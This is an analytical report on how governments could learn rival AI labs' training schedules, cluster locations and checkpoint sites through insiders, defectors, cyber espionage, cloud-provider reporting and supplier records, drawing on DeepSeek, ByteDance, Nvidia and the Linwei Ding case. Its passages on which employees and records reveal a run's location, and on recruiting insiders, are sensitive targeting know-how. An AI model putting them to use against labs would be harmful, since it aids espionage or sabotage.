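# Human sources and cyber espionage on rival AI labs: what they could reveal about training schedules and cluster locations

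## What would a state want to know about a rival's training run, and why is looking from outside not enough?

A frontier training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces or substantially improves one of the most capable AI models. Governments that compete in AI may want information about each other's runs to judge who is ahead, enforce export controls on chips, or check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, so they would also need to know what to threaten. Most of what governments learn about rival runs stays secret, but officials sometimes disclose a piece of it, as one did in February 2026 about the Chinese company DeepSeek.

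### The claim about DeepSeek

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest, still unreleased model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. US export controls bar Blackwell shipments to China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official added that the chips were "likely clustered" at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that Washington expected the company to remove technical indicators that might reveal it had used American chips. The official declined to say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

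Part of this was already public in December 2025, when the technology publication The Information reported, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwells. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centres in countries that permitted their sale, and after inspection the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) put the number at 2,000 to 2,300 chips. It also relayed a denial from DeepSeek, which said it was training on Nvidia's older H800 and the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend 910C. PhoneArena is a consumer phone site and a weak source for a company's statement, and the denial responds to the December report, not to the official. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters in February.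 A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

Reuters called the official's statement a confirmation of the earlier report. That may overstate it, because a reader who doesn't know how the government got its information can't tell whether it had its own evidence or had heard from the same people as the journalists.

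DeepSeek released the model, V4, in late April, some two months after Reuters had described it as due "as soon as next week". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favours tighter chip controls, noted that the V4 report does not name the chips used for training, though the V3 report did. The omission fits the official's forecast about hidden indicators, but a company under American scrutiny might leave out its hardware for other reasons too. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* described V4 as trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* noted that many outlets had reported Ascend training at DeepSeek, but that the company had not disclosed any in its model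 cards or technical reports. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does report that the company validated one piece of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but this does not establish which chips were used for training.

Technical evidence came only in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. His method examines a model's published weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Before training begins, a random-number generator fills the model with starting values, whose arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training overwrites most of these values but leaves a few almost untouched. DePue searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of random seed and layout for ones that reproduce those few. V4-Flash, the smaller of the two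 V4 models, matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched a Blackwell version with 152. The method also gave the correct result for all 24 models tested whose makers had disclosed their hardware.

The evidence for the type of chip is strong, at least for V4-Flash. The Vietnamese news site Soha, in *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, reported that a physical Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of that model's weights, 445 of them bit for bit, while an older H100 failed. But the article also noted that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and that the public code repository did not yet include V4-Pro's data. The fingerprint identifies only the chip on which DeepSeek created the starting values, and the company could in principle have moved the job to other hardware afterwards. DePue says his findings do not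 establish where the chips were. DeepSeek could have used chips in another country remotely.

Inner Mongolia is therefore the least supported part of the claim. In April, ZDNet Korea's *딥시크, V4 앞두고 내몽골行* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that DeepSeek was hiring server engineers and data-centre managers there. So the company had business in the region, but a job advertisement doesn't show what the machines were computing. The article interpreted the hiring as the first public sign that DeepSeek was moving away from dependence on outside cloud providers, which makes it a little uncertain in what sense the February site was "its" data centre.

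Washington was slow to act openly on whatever it knew. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### What runs on the machines

The official's word "clustered" has a technical sense. A cluster is a large group of AI chips networked to work on one job. No single chip is big or fast enough to train a frontier model, so engineers divide the model and its training data among thousands of them, and the chips exchange intermediate results throughout the run. One data centre may hold several clusters.

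V4-Pro gives an idea of the scale. It has 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), of which 49 billion are active for any one token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Unemployment Labs uses a common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in such a run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

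For V4-Pro this comes to 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁵ operations. DePue divides that by what a Blackwell chip can do at 35% utilisation and estimates that training took 2,000 to 2,500 chips two to three months. He gives a wider range of 750 to 6,000 chips, and both estimates assume that the training ran on Blackwells. As a check, the same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, for which DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.

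This long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, is called pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company then turned the pretrained model into separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist first studied worked examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate the specialists. So "the training of V4" was at least two pretraining runs, one for each model size, followed by many shorter jobs. The two core counts that DePue found suggest that even the two pretraining runs may have begun on different clusters.

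The finished model then has to answer users, and all these kinds of work can run on the same machines. During reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating text, which is also what it does for a customer. *DeepSeek-V4* groups the two, reporting that software the company tested on Nvidia and Huawei chips brought its largest speed-up, as much as 1.96 times, in reinforcement-learning attempts and high-speed serving. DeepSeek also wrote its low-level code so that pretraining, later training and serving give bit-identical results, which helps engineers move a model from one stage to the next.

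A program called a job scheduler therefore controls which computing job runs on which machines, when and with what priority. DeepSeek's report has a section on a "preemptible" service for generating reinforcement-learning attempts. In ordinary engineering usage, "preemptible" means that a scheduler may interrupt the work when something more urgent needs the machines. A pretraining run can also stop and resume, possibly at another site, because engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model.

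### Five questions for an intelligence service

Given all this, "where is the rival training its model?" is too coarse a thing to ask. A service that wanted to understand a run, let alone advise a government that was thinking of interfering with it, would have to break the question up:

1. Which run matters? A leading laboratory has many jobs in progress, and most are experiments or improvements to existing products. Only a few will yield a model that changes the standing of the two sides.
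2. Where does it execute? The answer has to reach down to the cluster. Knowing the company, the province or even the building still leaves several possibilities.
3. When does it start and end? If a run takes two or three months, an accurate report that arrives a quarter late describes something that is over.
4. How far has it got? Calendar time is a poor guide, since runs stall, restart and get extended. A model that is nearly complete may already be good enough to use.
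5. Do checkpoints exist elsewhere? If a recent copy sits at a second site, losing the cluster costs the rival only the work done since that copy, plus the time needed to find other chips.

The February claim answered the first question by pointing to an unreleased model, and it partly answered the second. It implied little more about timing than that training was finished or nearly finished, and it did not mention checkpoints.

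### What an outside observer can see

Analysts can use satellite pictures to watch a data centre go up, date its completion, and estimate its capacity from the power lines and cooling equipment. This puts limits on any training run there, which cannot start before the hall has a roof and electricity or use more power than the site receives. *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии*, published by the Russian trade site ServerNews in August 2026, relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans a one-gigawatt campus in Inner Mongolia, with the first part in operation by late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek therefore had not trained V4 there. Analysts can check claims like these against satellite pictures.

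It does much worse on a run inside a finished building, partly because the run may take up so little space. A standard rack of the newest Blackwells holds 72 chips, stands two metres tall and resembles a gigantic refrigerator, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. At that density, the chips in DePue's best estimate for V4-Pro would fill 28 to 35 racks. The article is about a Shanghai site that local media say is designed for up to 800,000 servers. Thirty or so racks would take up very little of it, and no photograph of the roof would show whether they were there.

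Heat and power draw look more promising, since a busy cluster consumes more than an idle one, but they may not show what the cluster is doing. DeepSeek says its tightly combined software puts computing, memory and networking under high load at the same time, which makes power the limiting factor. It measured the software's benefits on serving workloads, so a hall of chips answering customers may run about as hot as one training the next model. A sudden change in consumption might hint that a large job had started or stopped, but it could equally come from a fault, maintenance or a new client.

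Knowing who owns a data center also may not reveal which lab is using it. ServerNews reports that DeepSeek plans to keep renting capacity from other companies while it builds its own, and that more than a dozen companies have projects planned in the same area.

Imagery can therefore help with only two of the five questions, by narrowing down where a run might execute and ruling out some dates. It cannot identify the run that matters, measure its progress, or locate a checkpoint, which is a set of files that could be on any large enough storage system.

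Public records sometimes show what hardware is inside a building. In the Shanghai case, Bloomberg News identified Blackwell hardware from loan papers in which one company had pledged a rack as collateral and given its serial number. This is firmer evidence than any satellite image, but it covers only one rack, and the rest of the site's hardware remains unclear. DePue's method can connect a particular model to a type of chip, but it needs published weights, so it works only on models that a company chooses to release, and only after their release. His report on V4 appeared more than six months after the model came out.

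### The instruction to collect

The US government had put the task in writing before the DeepSeek claim. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that agencies "collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may have national security implications. The recommendation comes at the end of a list about encouraging AI adoption. It calls for collaboration between the intelligence community, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government centre that evaluates AI models. This mix suggests that the government expected spies to need help from people who understand large computers. The plan does not name a lead agency, set a deadline or specify how to collect the intelligence.

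Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the idea within days. Oliver Guest wrote that DeepSeek's earlier success seemed to have caught many policymakers completely off guard, even though some open sources had covered the company months before. If he is right, policymakers were surprised partly because they overlooked available information, and more secrets would not have fixed that. His colleague Jenny Marron observed that the three executive orders issued with the plan dealt only with promoting American AI, and asked whether the security parts would get orders too. The official's statement came seven months later, and because the official would not discuss sources, it is impossible to say whether the plan had anything to do with it.

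A state has three main kinds of covert source for learning what happens inside a data centre. A human source is a person who gives information to an intelligence service, knowingly or not. The most valuable might be an insider, someone with authorised access to a laboratory, a cloud provider or a supplier. Intercepted communications are messages, calls or conversations that a service captures without the participants' knowledge. Even when the service cannot read the content, it may learn something from the metadata, which shows who was in touch with whom, when, and how much they sent. Cyber espionage is covert entry into computer systems to collect information rather than to damage them. It is attractive here because the job scheduler, which tracks which job is running on which machines, is a computer system.

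## Who knows which run matters and where it executes?

Laboratories don't publish who on their staff knows what about an unreleased model. But the work is probably divided in much the same way at any company that trains on this scale, because each needs people to choose the model, find the chips, pay for them and keep them running. The account below uses an imaginary run to show what each group would need to know to do its job. Real companies will differ, and a cautious one will tell its staff less than described here.

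### One run from decision to completion

Suppose a laboratory decides to train a model on 100,000 chips for ninety days.

Research leaders decide on the run, probably months ahead. They choose the model's size, structure and training data by comparing designs in small experiments. They know why this run matters more than the others, which few people outside their circle could judge. They may not know or care which building it will run in.

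Once the decision is made, capacity planners reserve chips for the run. They keep the cluster calendar, so they know how many chips the run should get, when it should start, and which other work it will displace. They may know little about the run itself beyond its code name. They learn the schedule early, but it will change if a new data hall opens late.

Finance staff see a training run as spending. Running a hundred thousand chips for ninety days takes 216 million chip-hours, or $432 million at two dollars an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of its V3 model. No company spends that much without contracts and approvals. But a lease or purchase usually covers years of use, so the paperwork shows that the laboratory will have a large cluster and reveals much less about what will run there first.

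Data suppliers license text to the lab, or hire specialists to write problems and grade answers. They learn which subjects the lab cares about and when it wants delivery. A large rush order for chemistry problems, for example, suggests that the lab wants its next model to be good at chemistry. But the order doesn't show where the model will be trained, and it may be for a product update.

If the laboratory rents its machines, the cloud provider knows the customer's account, the site, the number of machines and the dates of the lease. The usual division of control limits what it knows about the job. According to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, the customer controls the operating systems, storage and applications but typically does not manage the underlying hardware. A provider that sees every machine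 in a hall working steadily for three months can guess that its customer is training something, but would have trouble telling what.

Infrastructure engineers start the training run and keep it running. Hardware fails often at this scale. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. After a serious fault, the run has to restart from a checkpoint, so the engineer on duty knows which machines are in use, how many training steps are complete and where the latest checkpoint is stored. That engineer may know the run's actual progress better than the person who approved its schedule.

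The chip vendor's support engineers come in when something is slow or broken. To help, they need to know the type and number of chips, the software, and how fast the job is running, all of which they can learn without hearing the model's name.

The end of the run is less definite than the beginning, because research leaders watch test scores and may stop early, extend the run, or go back to an older checkpoint and try again. Then the later stages of training begin, perhaps on other machines and under other engineers.

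The table relates this to the five questions from the previous section. The last column contains rough judgements, since nobody has published measurements of how quickly such information ages.

| Question | Who is likely to know | In what kind of record | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which run matters? | Research leaders and a few senior managers | Research plans, results of small experiments, requests for chips | Usually months, but one surprising result can change the plan in a day |
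| Where does it execute? | Infrastructure engineers and capacity planners; for rented machines, also the cloud provider | Job scheduler entries, reservation calendars, leases | Scheduler entries: hours or days. Leases: a year or more |
| When does it start and end? | Capacity planners know the plan, infrastructure engineers the actual dates | Reservation calendars, job logs | Planned dates can slip by weeks; the end date stays open until the run stops |
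| How far has it got? | Infrastructure engineers and the researchers who monitor the run | Training logs, test scores | Days |
| Do checkpoints exist elsewhere? | Infrastructure and storage engineers | Storage inventories, copying logs, backup policies | Inventories: hours. Policies: months |

The records that stay accurate longest, such as leases and purchase orders, mostly describe buildings and equipment, while those that describe the run itself go out of date within days. The people who can say why a run matters mostly don't know which machines it is using, so a state would usually need at least two sources to learn both.

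### Ranking jobs by size

Someone who had a list of jobs, with the number of chips and the duration of each, could rank them without knowing what any of them was for:

operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other. For the imaginary run, take a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about what Nvidia's H100 reaches in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a utilisation of 40%. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so:

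100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

An outsider would have to guess the utilisation. At 30% the total falls to 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 50% it rises to 3.9 × 10²⁶. A small experiment on 1,000 of the same chips for three days uses about 10²³ operations, 3,000 times fewer, so no plausible error in utilisation would change which run ranks higher.

Both the chip count and the duration are necessary, though. A job on 20,000 chips for two weeks looks larger on any given day than one on 5,000 chips for ninety days, but it uses 280,000 chip-days, compared with 450,000 for the longer job. A source who sees the machines only once can misjudge which job is larger, even if the observation is accurate. Restarts can also mislead, because a run that has crashed and resumed many times may appear in the records as many shorter jobs.

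The more serious difficulty is that the largest job may not be the most important. DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that alarmed investors and American policymakers in January 2025, is a good example. DeepSeek built it on V3, which had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. In a paper in *Nature* later that year, the company put the reinforcement learning and data preparation for R1 at about 147,000 hours on the same kind of chip. So the stage that changed everyone's opinion of the company took about 5% as much computing as the model underneath it. An observer who sorted DeepSeek's jobs by size would have put it well down the list. (R1 could not have existed without V3, so the large run mattered too. And 147,000 hours may leave out failed attempts.)

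An algorithmic test can be smaller still. Suppose the three-day experiment above tries a new training method that turns out to make training twice as efficient. If the gain carries over to full scale, the ninety-day run now achieves what would otherwise have taken 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The three-day test on 1,000 chips has then contributed as much as another 100,000 chips would over three months. Most such tests fail, and only someone who understands the results can tell which ones succeeded.

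Large jobs can be unimportant. A laboratory may use thousands of chips for weeks to update an existing product, generate training text for later use, or serve its customers. It may also spend heavily on a model that disappoints. Size is a reasonable way to decide which jobs to ask about first, but only someone who knows a job's purpose can say whether it matters.

### Why "where" may have several answers

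A single run can use several sites at once. In the simplest arrangement, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly merge their changes to the model. Links between buildings are slower than links inside them, so engineers try to send less data between sites or send it less often. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, on chips in more than one data centre. A complete account of where such a run executes would list every site. If one site goes down, the run may slow rather than stop.

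American regulators have had to allow for this. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026, discussed below, adds up computing power across "linked data centers". According to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, the term includes digitally linked sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data "as a unified whole". Replication is relevant here because a site that receives copies of a laboratory's data may hold its checkpoints.

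A laboratory can also move a run to another cluster. A full checkpoint of a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take up about 19 terabytes, assuming 12 bytes for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters to cover the weights and the running statistics that training needs. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy that in under half an hour. Finding enough chips at the new site would normally take much longer, unless the laboratory already has a second cluster whose work it can interrupt. In that case, a correct report of the run's location could be out of date by the next morning.

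When a lab rents computing capacity, the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the company training the model can be three separate firms, and they may be in three countries.

### Chinese developers' computing abroad

This arrangement is now common among Chinese companies. US rules stopped them from buying Nvidia's best chips, but for several years appeared to let them rent time on the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began to supply computing power to Chinese customers.

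The best documented case is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, on a plan for about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing about 36,000 chips. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* relays the report and adds that Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance there since February 2025. Aolani says its customers do not own the chips.

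Several companies must know about such a cluster. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* names Aolani as the owner and operator and Aivres, a server builder, as the supplier. Nvidia told the site that its field operations, finance and compliance teams evaluate every cloud partner before it can receive Nvidia products. With ByteDance, that makes four companies with records of the project, not counting lenders or the providers of the building and electricity. The Journal based its account on company registry documents and people familiar with the arrangements.

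A state that knew everything in the lease still couldn't identify a run without finding out what ByteDance was doing with the machines. ByteDance planned to use the cluster both for research and to meet demand from customers outside China. By the estimate in the previous section, V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, so a cluster of 36,000 could hold at least fourteen runs of that size at once.

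Nobody outside the industry seems to know how much computing power Chinese developers rent in total. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* treats the real figure as unknown and says that if providers track it, they do not share it with the public or, as far as its writer knows, with the US government.

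The total may now fall. On 12 November, Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before Washington could restrict it. By 2 December the restrictions were in place, and Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) cited four people who said the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives.

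### What cloud providers have to tell the US government

A government can learn some of this without spying by requiring providers to report it. The United States has tried several versions of this approach, but only one would have provided information about training runs themselves.

The proposal, made in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that cloud companies should have "the burden of knowing" which of their biggest customers were training the biggest models. She added that what the government did with the information would depend on what it found, according to Asia Financial's *US Plans New Rules for Cloud Firms*. The proposal relied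 partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It does not seem to have taken effect, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, still described cloud access as unregulated in May 2026.

Carnegie suspected that this neglect might be deliberate. It argued that leaving the cloud open let the US government see what Chinese technology companies were doing, gave American providers market share, and gave the government leverage it could use later. But if providers really do not report what their Chinese customers rent, the government may see little unless it asks them, compels them or breaks into their systems.

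A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department a broader power to control remote use of restricted chips as it controls their shipment. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

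The Commerce Department went ahead without it, and its Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026. Legal 500's *BIS Issues New Export Controls Targeting Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the date it took effect. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites about 750 H100s as the equivalent.

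That threshold is low for frontier training. Under the earlier assumptions, 750 H100s running for ninety days perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of what V4-Pro took, so they would need more than a year to train a similar model. Any rented cluster that could train one in a few months should therefore be well over the threshold.

The rule produces information mainly through suppliers, who must ask foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre won't or can't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers an intermediary that rents the machines in its own name and trains a model for a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have ninety days, until mid-February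 2027, to obtain a licence.

Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, except where the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Exporters using this exemption must report to the US government every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the required contents as the parties and their parent companies, the destination and any further end users, the product, its performance, the quantity and the date. An official could use these reports to work out quite precisely how many chips went to which country and for whom, but the listed contents don't include jobs, schedules or checkpoints.

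The new control applies to chips sent abroad, and Carnegie noted that the department has few tools to restrict remote access to machines inside the United States. It is also unclear whether the rule is fully lawful. WilmerHale points out that the department used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. It also notes that the department supported the bill in Congress, apparently because it thought it needed more authority.

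The rule might even leave Washington knowing less. A Chinese laboratory that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia leaves records with companies that American officials can question. If it moves to Huawei chips in China, as the report of 2 December suggests may happen with some work, Chinese suppliers will hold the comparable records. Other governments are starting to collect their own data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

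### What Nvidia's records held about DeepSeek

There is some direct evidence for only one supplier, the chip vendor. On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about documents Nvidia had given the committee. According to his letter, the records show that Nvidia's technology development staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia reported internally that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. Other material discussed offering DeepSeek's model to Nvidia's business customers as a packaged product.

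As a supplier, Nvidia knew the type of chip, the total amount of work and something about the methods. Combined with the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek disclosed for V3, this also gives a duration, since 2.788 million chip-hours divided by 2,048 is about 1,361 hours, or 57 days if the whole cluster worked without a break. Nvidia acquired the information in the ordinary course of business. Moolenaar himself wrote that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as a legitimate commercial partner deserving standard technical support.

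The letter is weaker evidence of secret knowledge than it seems, because the chip-hour figure and the phrase about co-design are both in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3. Nvidia's staff may have been summarising that public report. Moolenaar, who was arguing for strict enforcement of chip controls, quotes only short passages, so a reader can't tell how much more the documents contain. The letter does not mention a data centre, the dates of the run or the location of a checkpoint. Nvidia may not have known these details, or Moolenaar may have had no reason to mention them.

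It does show how such records can reach a government. The committee asked Nvidia for them, and Nvidia produced them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also requested Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore police, according to the official account in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Washington can make such demands of an American supplier, but Beijing would need a covert source to learn the same things from Nvidia about an American laboratory.

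Even for Washington, the method depends on the customer dealing openly with its supplier. Nvidia probably has no comparable file on the Blackwell chips in the official's February claim, because a company that trains on smuggled chips has good reason not to ask Nvidia for help.

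## What could insiders and defectors reveal?

A company that hides its chips from the vendor still has to tell some employees about them, because someone must install the machines, reserve them for a training run and restart the run when it fails. These employees can also explain things that are not in any supplier's files.

### What a person can add to a record

Someone who works on a computing job could easily explain its purpose, which may be unclear from scheduler data alone. Suppose an intelligence service has obtained one line from a job scheduler, showing that a job called "Heron" (an invented name) has 40,000 chips, high priority and a planned length of ten weeks. The size suggests that Heron matters, but it could be the lab's next flagship model, a second attempt at something that failed, or a project that managers will cancel if a smaller test goes badly.

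Laboratories do use code names. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, known internally as Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague had been admitted to the project before discussing it in shared office space. An outsider who found "Strawberry" in a calendar would have learned very little.

A job's priority in the scheduler is also easy to misread, because it only determines which job waits when there aren't enough machines. Customer traffic may outrank the next model because an outage loses money immediately, even if the company's leaders care far more about the model. A manager would know which jobs the company would sacrifice to keep a particular run going.

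A lab's intentions are the hardest thing to find in its records, since many of them concern situations that haven't arisen. Nobody may have written down whether the lab would release an unfinished model if a competitor moved first, or relocate a training run if it thought the site was in danger. For a government trying to deter a rival, this information could be worth more than the address of a cluster. It is also less reliable, because an employee who sounds certain about the leadership's plans may be repeating office talk.

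### Kinds of human source

A recruited insider has agreed to keep supplying information, so an intelligence service can ask follow-up questions and track a training run as it happens. The insider's job determines what he or she can report. Silicon Valley has had at least one such insider, Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private data linked to the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in October 2026.

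A volunteer approaches the service without being asked and chooses what to bring, usually whatever was within reach. The first delivery may therefore be large but leave out what the service most needs to know. The service also has to consider that the volunteer may be a fabricator or a double agent. A genuine volunteer who goes back to work can become as useful as a recruited insider.

Employees who change firms take what they remember with them, usually legally. They know the old lab's plans as of their last day, including which model comes next and roughly when. Companies take the risk seriously. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and Elon Musk's xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI. A foreign state learns something only if the new employer passes it on or the state's intelligence officers reach the employee directly.

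A defector can talk openly for weeks and explain how the whole organisation works, including who makes decisions, what the code names mean, and where the lab usually copies its checkpoints. But a defector's access ends on the day of departure, and the lab soon knows who has left and can change the schedule. There is no well-known case of a defector from a frontier AI lab.

Finally, some people talk without realising that they are a source. OpenAI's security training includes the story of a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee and asks about work. The Journal describes this as a training scenario, so it may never have happened. An employee who complains in such a conversation about having to work every weekend until the end of March has given away a rough end date for a training run without naming a model. The employee would probably become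 suspicious if the stranger asked which cluster the model was on.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, call Silicon Valley gossip "a surprisingly reliable source of information" about what is coming next in frontier AI, at least for those who know the right people. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a consultancy on AI and national security. They interviewed more than 100 specialists but don't say how often the gossip was right.

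The table gives rough judgements for each kind of source, assuming that the person is honest.

| Source | What he or she could probably answer | How fresh the answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited insider | An engineer: where the run executes, how far it has got, where checkpoints are. A research leader: which run matters | Days to weeks, depending on how often the person can report |
| Volunteer | Whatever was within reach | Days at first contact; later, the same as a recruited insider if he or she stays in the job |
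| Employee who changes firms | Which run comes next and its planned dates | Correct on the last day of work. Plans stay useful for months, locations for days or weeks |
| Defector | All that he or she knew, including the policy on checkpoints | As above, but the lab may change its plans once it notices the departure |
| Person who talks unwittingly | Perhaps which run matters, and very rough dates | Current but vague |

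### The Linwei Ding case

The best documented theft by an AI insider does not fit neatly into any of these types. Google hired Linwei Ding, a software engineer, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models that used them. On 21 May 2022 he began copying files to a personal account, and by 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000.

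Within a month of the first upload, a start-up in Beijing called Rongshu had offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. He spent that winter in China and joined meetings with investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded a company of his own, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. One of its documents claimed experience with "Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform", which Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade". ("Card" here means an AI chip on its circuit board.)

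Prosecutors sorted the stolen trade secrets into seven categories. Three describe hardware: the components of the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs; the machines and larger systems built from TPUs; and the equivalent systems for GPUs, which Google buys. Another two cover the chip and the software of a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The last two, which are the most closely related to training runs, consist of design documents for the software that links groups of TPUs and GPUs and allocates them to different workloads.

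Two of the seven categories deal directly with the software that runs large clusters. The department doesn't say how many files each category contained, so their share of the material is unknown. None of the categories mentions Google's Cluster Management System by name. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the announcement of the first charges in March 2024, describes this system as the "brain" of the data centres because it organises, prioritises and assigns tasks. This makes it a job scheduler, and Zhisuan proposed to build a system of the same kind.

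Google took 587 days from Ding's first upload to discover what he had done. It noticed a later batch sooner, which he uploaded from China on 2 December 2023. When an investigator questioned him, Ding said he had wanted evidence of his own work. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and he did not mention the earlier files. On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

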